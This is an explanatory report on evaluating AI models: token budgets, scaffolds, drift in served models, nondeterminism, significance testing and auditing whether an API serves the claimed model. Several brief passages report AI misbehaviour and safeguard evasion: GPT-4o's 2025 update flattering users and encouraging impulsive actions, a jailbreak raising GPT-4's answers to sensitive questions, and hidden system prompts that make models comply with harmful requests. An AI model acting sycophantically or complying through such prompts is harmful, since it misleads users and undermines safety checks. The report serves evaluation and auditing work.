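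But a joint testing exercise reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found almost no benefit from raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million. One model hit the limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but the researchers' simulated budgets indicated that it was mostly using its tokens unproductively.

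The age of the models probably explains much of the disagreement. According to the online summary, older models plateaued quickly because they planned poorly and lost track of what they had done, while those released after November 2025 kept improving. A token limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, so evaluators need to recheck the limit for each new model.

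How much a larger budget helps also depends on the kind of task. In a July 2026 study, AISI increased the token budget step by step across several benchmarks. Extra tokens helped most when agents could check their own work by running code or trying an exploit, as The Decoder reported. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, but in a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models.

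Evaluators can draw such curves without repeating every run at each budget. They run the agent with a high limit, record how much it had used when it succeeded, and count the success only for budgets at least that large. *Beyond Success Rate* considers this the most credible comparison because the model and its steps are the same at every budget. This method assumes that the agent would have taken the same steps under a lower limit, which is doubtful in a set-up like that of *Agent in a Bottle*, where agents could look up their remaining tokens and might hurry when few were left.

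Evaluators can also use the same total for one long attempt or divide it among several short ones. AISI says that a long attempt gives the agent room for extended work, while parallel attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If a 1-million-token attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. If the task needs 3 million tokens of work, all ten will fail, although a single attempt with 10 million might succeed. A report that gives only the total doesn't show how the tokens were divided.

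A bigger budget doesn't always make up for a weaker scaffold. On the tasks in *AgentXploit*, OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded on 38.4 per cent of attempts with its default token cap and 45.8 per cent with four times as many tokens. When its cap matched the budget of the authors' own specialised scaffold, Codex reached 46.3 per cent and the specialised scaffold reached 59.3 per cent. If both used the same model, the scaffold accounts for the 13-point difference. The authors designed the specialised scaffold, so they may also have tuned it more carefully than Codex.

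### One scaffold for all models, or one for each

A common scaffold makes comparisons easier. If ten models run in the same program with the same tools and limits, the evaluator's skill at adapting the scaffold can't favour one of them. Using the same setup over time also helps keep a trend consistent. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If AISI had raised the limit for only the newest models, part of the increase would have come from the larger budget.

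The same scaffold can still suit some models better than others. ARC Prize's first prompt led GPT and Gemini models to leave no notes, and discarding private reasoning is a greater handicap for a model trained to rely on it. The interface may also have differed between models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

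A scaffold tuned to each model comes closer to showing the most that model can do, which is what matters for a claim about theft or misuse. But tuning effort is hard to equalise. If a team spends a month on one model and a day on another, the difference between the models' scores partly reflects the team's own work. Tuning on the test's own tasks is worse, because the scaffold may end up containing the answers. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

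François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, suggested that fair tuning could include general API settings available to every customer, but not harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. Providers would then use different settings, which he called a potential "parity issue" but considered acceptable if evaluators clearly reported the settings and the cost. His rule works well for measuring general intelligence but is too strict for testing dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can build a scaffold for a specific crime.

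For safety work, it makes sense to test a model with both a common scaffold and a tuned one. The common scaffold allows comparison with earlier models, and the tuned scaffold gives a better estimate of what a skilled user could get the model to do. If the budget covers only one, the choice should depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A claim that a model is not dangerous requires the tuned scaffold.

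### The scaffold an attacker would build

A sceptic might object that attackers will use neither. They can write their own scaffold, concentrate on a single target, step in when the agent gets stuck and keep trying for months. Results for Claude Opus 5 partly support this objection. ARC Prize scored it at 30.16 per cent in July, but Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, later claimed 99.95 per cent for the same model with its own harness. TNW reported that Nvidia had also built a harness, with which Opus 5 cleared every level. These results would be less impressive if the developers used the public games, which they could study in advance. Even so, the July figure would have been a weak basis for a safety decision that depended on what Opus 5 could do.

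Evaluators can report results for a range of identified configurations. They might test the model in a common scaffold, in the developer's own product and in the strongest scaffold they can build, each with several budgets. A reader worried about a criminal with $1,000 can then look for the result closest to that case, and one worried about a government can look at the most expensive runs. If someone later builds a better scaffold, evaluators can test the same checkpoint in it and measure how much it improves the results.

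The highest score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. It is more reassuring if scores stay far below the level of concern in every scaffold and stop rising as the budget grows. If they are still rising at the largest budget, as they were on AISI's cyber ranges, the evaluators have not found the model's limit and can't use the highest score as evidence that an attacker with more money would fail.

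## Change over time and variation between runs

Suppose a model solves 62 of an evaluator's 100 tasks. A month later, with the same model name, settings and scaffold, it solves 54. The provider may have changed what it serves under that name, which evaluators call drift. The score may also have dropped without any such change, because a model's answers vary from run to run. To distinguish between these explanations, the evaluator needs to know how much an unchanged model's score varies.

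### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In an early study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each snapshot whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

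When asked whether numbers were prime, the June version of GPT-4 skipped the steps and answered only yes or no, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called almost every number composite (not prime). Half the numbers were composite, so about half of its answers were right.

The researchers also gave the models 50 easy programming problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests dropped from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, contrary to the instructions. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share rose from 52 to 70 per cent over the same period.

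The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", and they judged both equally bad at the task. They also distinguished a model's capability, which comes mostly from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper fine-tuning. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

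Chen and colleagues then added composites to their test, and the figures of 84.0 and 51.1 per cent come from this revision. The March version did much better than chance on the new set, which seems to contradict the reply. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or divisible by 3 or 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise easy composites but only guess at hard ones.

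Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a lower score does not prove that a model has lost a capability, but a lack of evidence for a loss doesn't rule one out. This matters for dangerous capabilities because an update can make a model less willing to help without making it less able. GPT-4 directly answered 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June. When the researchers added a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, it answered 78 per cent in March and 31 per cent in June. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

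The researchers also measured how much an unchanged model varies by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Between the two runs, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between March and June, 27 per cent of answers changed, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

### Four days of a different GPT-4o

The two GPT-4 snapshots had different dates in their labels, but in April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name or announcing the update in advance. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the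 previous version that took about 24 hours.

Someone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT that week could have used the old model, the new model, or the new model with a revised prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two evaluators testing at the same time could have used different models. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since launching the model in May 2024.

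Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and the company released the update. An evaluator who checks for drift with mathematics and programming tasks could also miss this kind of change.

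### Three faults in the serving software

A served model's behavior can also change unintentionally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. All three were in the infrastructure that runs the models, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed them.

The first problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context length. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share varied by platform, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google Cloud.

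The second fault came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in the code that picks the next token. The calculation mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations,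 so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Anthropic made the repair by replacing the approximate method with an exact one. This also changed the served model a little, and Anthropic warned that it could slightly change which tokens fall inside the top-p limit.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a model's success rate on short tasks fell from 60 to 30 per cent when requests went to the wrong servers. Misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would then lower the overall score by 0.24 points, and misrouting 16 per cent would lower it by only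 4.8 points.

Agents may have been affected more because they make many requests for each task. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, 55 per cent of tasks with 100 requests would include at least one misrouted request. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so later requests in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first. The fault would therefore have affected fewer tasks, but each more severely. Repeated runs that share a server are also not independent, so averaging them protects less against the fault than averaging independent runs would.

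Evaluators should record the time of every request so that they can compare it with the provider's incident log, though they may have to wait for the details. Anthropic's log entry *Model output quality* (2025) linked to the full technical account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

Drift has continued since then. In September 2026 OpenAI repaired the image fault in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and in October Google began routing requests for one Gemini model to its successor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

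### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

The same prompt often gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the answers should be identical. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which an open model with 235 billion weights was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

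All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Small differences like this one led to many different texts.

The cause lies in how computers add. They store most numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

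(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 both times

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240, because 1238 rounds to 1240

Real computers use binary digits and usually keep more of them, but the order of addition still matters. A model adds thousands of numbers at each step, so a different order can shift a logit slightly and, as with rounded weights, reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied.

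Even when an evaluator sends the same prompt, the order of the additions can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can take one request and do all of its additions in sequence. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may divide one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums, which changes the order of the additions.

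Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed variation between runs on processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, an explanation the lab found incomplete. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control the batch.

To fix this, the company rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order at every batch size. For example, when the model processes 1,000 earlier tokens, the usual software might split them into four groups of 250 or into a different number of groups, depending on the load. The new version always uses groups of 256, with a smaller one at the end. After these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

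The remedy slowed the model. In a test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the new software. The results can still change with a different processor or software version, so an evaluator who runs the weights has to record both. Customers of a hosted model can't apply the remedy themselves.

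This variation can affect scores as well as wording. Atil and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs with the same input and supposedly deterministic settings (cited in Messina and Scotta, 2026, *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*).

Messina and Scotta propose expressing this hidden randomness as a "background temperature". They run a small open model under controlled conditions at a series of known temperatures and measure how often its outputs are identical. They then find the temperature at which the small model varies as much as the hosted model does at temperature zero. The result depends on the reference model, so they recommend averaging over several. An evaluator could report the background temperature beside the nominal one.

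### The same text, the same odds or the same conclusion

People who call a result reproducible may mean that a second run gives identical outputs, that each output has the same chance of occurring in both runs, or that both runs support the same conclusion.

Identical outputs are useful for finding faults, because if the software is deterministic, a single changed character proves that something in the model, the software or the input is different. But they can misrepresent a model's ability. A model with a 51 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly will be right every time at temperature zero, and a trivial change that lowers the chance to 49 per cent will make it wrong every time. A model that finds a working attack in 2 per cent of attempts at an ordinary temperature may never find it at temperature zero, but an attacker who tries 100 times at the ordinary temperature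 has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. *Distributional Variability Is the Heartbeat of Artificial Cognition* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether language models should inherit the ideal of identical output from classical software.

For a hosted model, an identical distribution of outputs is a better standard. Two services meet it if each possible answer to a prompt has the same probability on both, even if no two of their texts match. Matching answers at temperature zero don't establish this, because two models can have the same most likely token while one gives it a probability of 51 per cent and the other 99 per cent. Anthropic's service failed this standard during the second fault, although most of the affected answers may have looked normal.

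Evaluations often only need to agree on the conclusion to support a decision, even if their scores differ. If a developer would restrict a model that solves at least 80 per cent of the tasks, scores of 62 and 54 per cent lead to the same choice. If the limit were 58 per cent, they would lead to opposite choices, even if the model had not changed. Agreement is weak evidence, however, if the test would probably have given the same result whatever the model could do. For example, two evaluators who both use a scaffold that deletes the model's notes may both conclude that it can't do long tasks, even if it could do them with its notes.

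### Testing a fall from 62 to 54

To decide whether 62 and 54 successes indicate drift, an evaluator can begin by assuming that nothing changed. The best estimate of the success rate is then 116 out of 200, or 58 per cent. The standard test divides the observed difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(0.58 × 0.42 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.08 / 0.0698 ≈ 1.15

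By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. A gap of 8 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these results do not establish drift.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 6, so the results neither establish a change nor rule one out. An evaluator who reports "no significant change" without this interval might lead readers to think the model was stable, when the test could have missed a large fall.

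A bigger test would be more informative. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 62 to 54 per cent, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, the number of tasks in each run has to be roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.08² ≈ 590

The 0.84 comes from choosing 80 per cent power. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

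These formulas assume that all the results are independent. They would not be if the 100 tasks were ten versions each of ten problems, since a model that solves one version will probably solve the others. If the correlation between versions were 0.5, the 100 tasks would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings and therefore treats the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. He also cites Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. Correcting for that would reduce an apparent *z* of 2.5 to between 1.0 and 1.5.

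If the evaluator used the same 100 tasks in both months, comparing the results task by task can give a much more sensitive test. Tasks with the same result both times say nothing about the direction of change, so the test uses only those that the model solved in one month but not the other. If it solved *b* tasks only in the first month and *c* only in the second, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A drop from 62 to 54 means that *b* is 8 more than *c*, but many pairs of numbers fit:

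| Solved only in the first month | Solved only in the second month | z |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 12 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.31 |

The first row is about what we would expect if success in one month were unrelated to success in the next, in which case pairing the results has no benefit. In the last row, the results of only 12 tasks changed, 10 of them for the worse, which is fairly good evidence of drift. If results usually changed this little, about 145 tasks, rather than 590, would give 80 per cent power.

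METR's GPT-5 agent had mixed results on about a third of longer tasks, which gives an idea of how many results might change by chance. Suppose a third of the tasks in a 100-task test each have a 50 per cent chance of success, and the rest always come out the same. Between two runs of an unchanged model, about 17 tasks would change result, and the total number of successes would differ by 8 or more about one time in fifteen. Running each task several times a month would reduce this noise and show which tasks are unstable.

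Even a significant fall in score may come from a change in the evaluator's own software or scoring rather than a change in the provider's model. As a precaution, the evaluator can also run an open model on its own computers with the same tasks and scaffold. If that model's score falls too, the cause is probably in the test setup.

### Watching a served model

Evaluators can look for drift by sending the same prompts on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT over several months. ChatGPT's score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 58.07 per cent in March to 48.20 per cent in April. Scores across the tests were stable in April and May, then changed noticeably again between June and July. Jumps between stable periods suggest that OpenAI had released new versions, and roughly when.

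Kaplan applies to such checks the discipline that laboratories apply to a set of scales:

1. Run the prompts twice on the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size indicates how much is noise.
2. Make a change of known strength and see whether the check detects it. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful.
3. Repeat the prompts after each interval or update and compare the answers.
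4. If no change appears, report how large a change the check could have missed.

An evaluator of a hosted model can't retrain it for the second step, but could lower its reasoning effort or test an open model before and after rounding its weights.

With a modest number of prompts, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge that scored the answers, so adding prompts helped more than improving the judge would have. The harmful training mainly increased self-interested choices and compliance with harmful requests, and a single average over all prompts would have hidden this.

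One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice until 90 per cent of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who checked only the default setting would have missed the change, so it makes sense to run the prompts with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan deliberately caused the drift in small models, and a provider's ordinary update might have different effects.

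A few very simple prompts can also reveal a change. *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 Behavioral Fingerprint* reports that the model answered 42 in 22 of 24 samples when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. If it gave 42 in only 10 of 24 samples a month later, *z* would be about 3.7. This would be strong evidence that the served model had changed, but the evaluator would have to repeat the hacking tasks to find out whether it had become any better at them.

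Frequent checks create false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent error rate, twelve monthly checks of an unchanged model have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Evaluators can require a larger difference before they raise an alarm, or repeat the test with new runs after an alarm.

Some APIs return the probability of each likely next token along with the text, which can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for monitoring. Suppose the probability that a model answers "yes" to a certain prompt falls from 62 to 54 per cent. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 590 samples on each occasion to detect this reliably. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can read the change directly and needs only enough repetitions to measure the small variation that batching causes.

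To compare all the tokens at once, evaluators can use a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of several that Messina and Scotta suggest for measuring variation between runs:

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

*p_i* is the earlier probability of token *i* and *q_i* is the later one. *D* is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In the yes-or-no example, *D* is about 0.013. The evaluator would compare this value with those from repeated requests on a single day.

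However, many APIs do not provide these probabilities (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). The probabilities could also look normal while the answers are faulty. If an API reports them before the software picks a token, they would not show a fault in the picking, such as Anthropic's third. Evaluators who can get the probabilities should therefore still check some complete answers.

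### Expiry and retest dates

A chemist can set a test item's expiry or retest date by storing samples and measuring how fast they break down. A hosted model has no comparable rate of decay. It may stay the same for months and then change within hours, so its past stability is a poor guide to how long a test result will remain current.

A retest date for a hosted model would limit how long anyone relies on an old result without checking it. The interval should depend on the stakes, as the OECD expects for test items in general. A company that uses a score to choose a writing assistant might check twice a year. A government that relies on a model's refusal to help with weapons might want to check every week, and again whenever the provider announces an update or an incident. An expiry date makes sense when the provider has said it will withdraw the snapshot or replace the model behind the name.

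Scheduled checks can miss short faults. Monthly checks, for example, could have missed Anthropic's second fault, which lasted nine days at most. Evaluators should also run a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of each evaluation, and at intervals in between if it takes several days. Running the tasks in random order also helps, because if all the biology tasks run on Monday and all the hacking tasks on Tuesday, a one-day fault could look like a weakness in one subject.

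Providers can notice such faults more easily than outside evaluators can. After its 2025 failures, Anthropic committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use. Outside evaluators still need their own checks, because a provider may not have a test for the behaviour they care about. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy.

An evaluator that runs downloaded weights on its own computers does not need an expiry date, but it should still retest after replacing a processor or updating the software. If a retest finds a change, the earlier result remains valid for what the evaluator tested at the time of the earlier test, but people should stop citing it as a description of the current service.

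## Checking identity without access to the weights

GLP requires the sponsor and the laboratory to agree on how to verify the identity of a test item that the sponsor supplies. A chemist can test a sample in a spectrometer, but an outside evaluator of an AI model often has only API access and can't hash the weight files, which stay on the provider's computers.

The evaluator can compare the model's answers with those from a copy known to be genuine. With the provider's help, the evaluator can also get a report signed by the hardware, a mathematical proof, or a signed statement from the developer. These methods differ in what they establish, whom the evaluator must trust, and how much they cost.

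### Asking the model what it is

The simplest check is to ask the model for its name. Cai and colleagues asked several open models, which gave their family and developer, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind". The models answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. A provider can also defeat the check with a system prompt. Three models from companies other than Meta identified themselves correctly much less often after the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI".

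Benchmark scores are not much better for detecting small changes. Qwen2-72B scored 82.17 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 81.99 per cent with its weights rounded to 8 bits. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

An evaluator can't rely on exact text matches either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two open models, with the models set to pick the most likely token at every step. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. Differences in software and hardware alone can cause this, so a mismatch doesn't show that a provider has swapped the model.

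### Comparing two collections of answers

A better test compares the distributions of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a way to do this for models with public weights. The evaluator runs a reference copy, sends the same prompts to it and to the API, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The evaluator then tests whether the API's answers resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble each other.

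The measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *y* and *y′* are two reference answers to a prompt, and *z* and *z′* are two answers from the API, then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

E stands for an average over many pairs, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions where both answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers match at 40 per cent of positions on average, two API answers also match at 40 per cent, and a reference answer matches an API answer at only 28 per cent. The MMD is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.24. If both sources used the same model and settings, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero, apart from random variation.

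To estimate how large an MMD chance alone could produce, the evaluator can pool the two collections, then repeatedly split them at random and recalculate the MMD. The observed MMD counts as significant if it is larger than 95 per cent of the recalculated values.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 per cent. The changes included rounding the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test could also detect light fine-tuning, even when the new training data had little to do with the test prompts.

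Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one model. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Measured by the MMD, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed using optimisations that alter the output.

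These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today. They also don't show that any of the companies swapped a model. A significant result means that the answers came from a different distribution, but rounded weights, a hidden system prompt or a software fault could also cause that.

A trivial difference in the output can trigger an alarm. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the MMD test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and the test raised an alarm every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text and disrupted the position-by-position comparison. After the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell to about 21 per cent.

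### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that wants to save money without being caught might send only some requests to a cheaper model. This weakens the MMD test very quickly. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the difference between the two average answers shrinks in proportion to ρ, and the MMD is the square of that difference:

MMD of the mixture = ρ² × MMD of a full replacement

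In the example above, replacing 10 per cent of the answers would lower the MMD from 0.24 to 0.0024. The chance variation in the measurement shrinks only in proportion to the number of answers, so the evaluator would need roughly 100 times as many to detect the substitution. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a Llama model's answers with answers from its 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have with no substitution.

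The MMD test also repeats each prompt many times, and a provider might notice this and send those requests to the right model. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that needs only one API answer per prompt, so it can use ordinary-looking questions:

1. Send a prompt to the API once and to the reference copy 100 times.
2. Score every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens each of its tokens was. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
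3. Find the share of reference answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If 37 of the 100 score lower, the result is 0.37.
4. Repeat with other prompts. If the models are the same, the results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The test measures departures from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For *n* prompts, with the results sorted from smallest to largest as r₁ to rₙ, it is

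ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Each term compares a result with the value it would have if the results were perfectly even.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of each test over substitution shares from 0 to 100 per cent. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B, their test scored 0.392 and the MMD test 0.214. Both scored below 0.05 against the 8-bit version, too low to be useful. Both did well at detecting hidden system prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, with their test scoring between 0.858 and 0.895. For a safety evaluator, missing an 8-bit copy may be less serious than missing such a prompt.

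### Counting the answers that stand out

Honest providers may also run the same model with different temperatures and repetition penalties, or add a default system prompt. A test that compares an API with a single reference setup can therefore wrongly flag an honest provider for substituting another model. If the evaluator raises the threshold to prevent this, the test may miss real substitutions.

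Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate the two effects. Their idea is that a provider's settings shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The evaluator needs the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

For each token *t*, the surprisal *s_t* is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gave to that token. *H_t* and *σ_t²* are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point under the model. *z* is near zero for a typical answer and high for one with many unexpected tokens.

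API-TAIL recalculates these scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and chooses the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that the provider's settings cause. API-TAIL then counts the answers with a *z* above 3. To set the threshold, the researchers generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that audits of the genuine model exceeded at most 5 per cent of the time, and used the highest of these counts.

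Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The false alarm rate was at most 0.069 on every endpoint. They classified these endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short probe, so nobody had confirmed which weights the servers were running.

For the substitution tests, Mei and colleagues mixed real API answers from other models with answers they generated from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10 per cent substitution, their test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. They also adapted the two older tests to allow for the same range of honest configurations. Neither detected the main substitutes at 10 per cent substitution, although the inventors of those tests might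 have adapted them better.

The results depended heavily on the substitute. The following figures are for an API that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Substitute | Power at 5% | Power at 10% | Power at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
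| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The last two rows are for the same older release of the claimed model. The test detected this release fairly often when an outside provider served it, but almost never when it came from the developer's platform, even with 400 requests. Part of what the test detected was therefore probably the way the outside provider served the model.

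Substitution remains difficult to detect when it affects only a small share of requests, because the evaluator may see very few substituted answers. In the four combinations of model and request format that Mei and colleagues tested, API-TAIL raised an alarm only if more than 5 to 8 of the 200 answers stood out. About 20 answers come from the other model at 10 per cent substitution, but only about two do at 1 per cent, too few to trigger an alarm on their own even if both are very unusual.

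An alarm also has more than one possible cause. API-TAIL flagged one Qwen endpoint in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. The endpoint's provider openly adds its own system prompt. An evaluator would want to know about that prompt, but it isn't evidence that the provider changed the weights.

### Closed models have no independent reference

All of these tests need reference answers, and outsiders can't generate them for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. The closest substitute is answers from the developer's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used official APIs as the reference in its study of "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it. It found 187 academic papers with results obtained through 17 such services.

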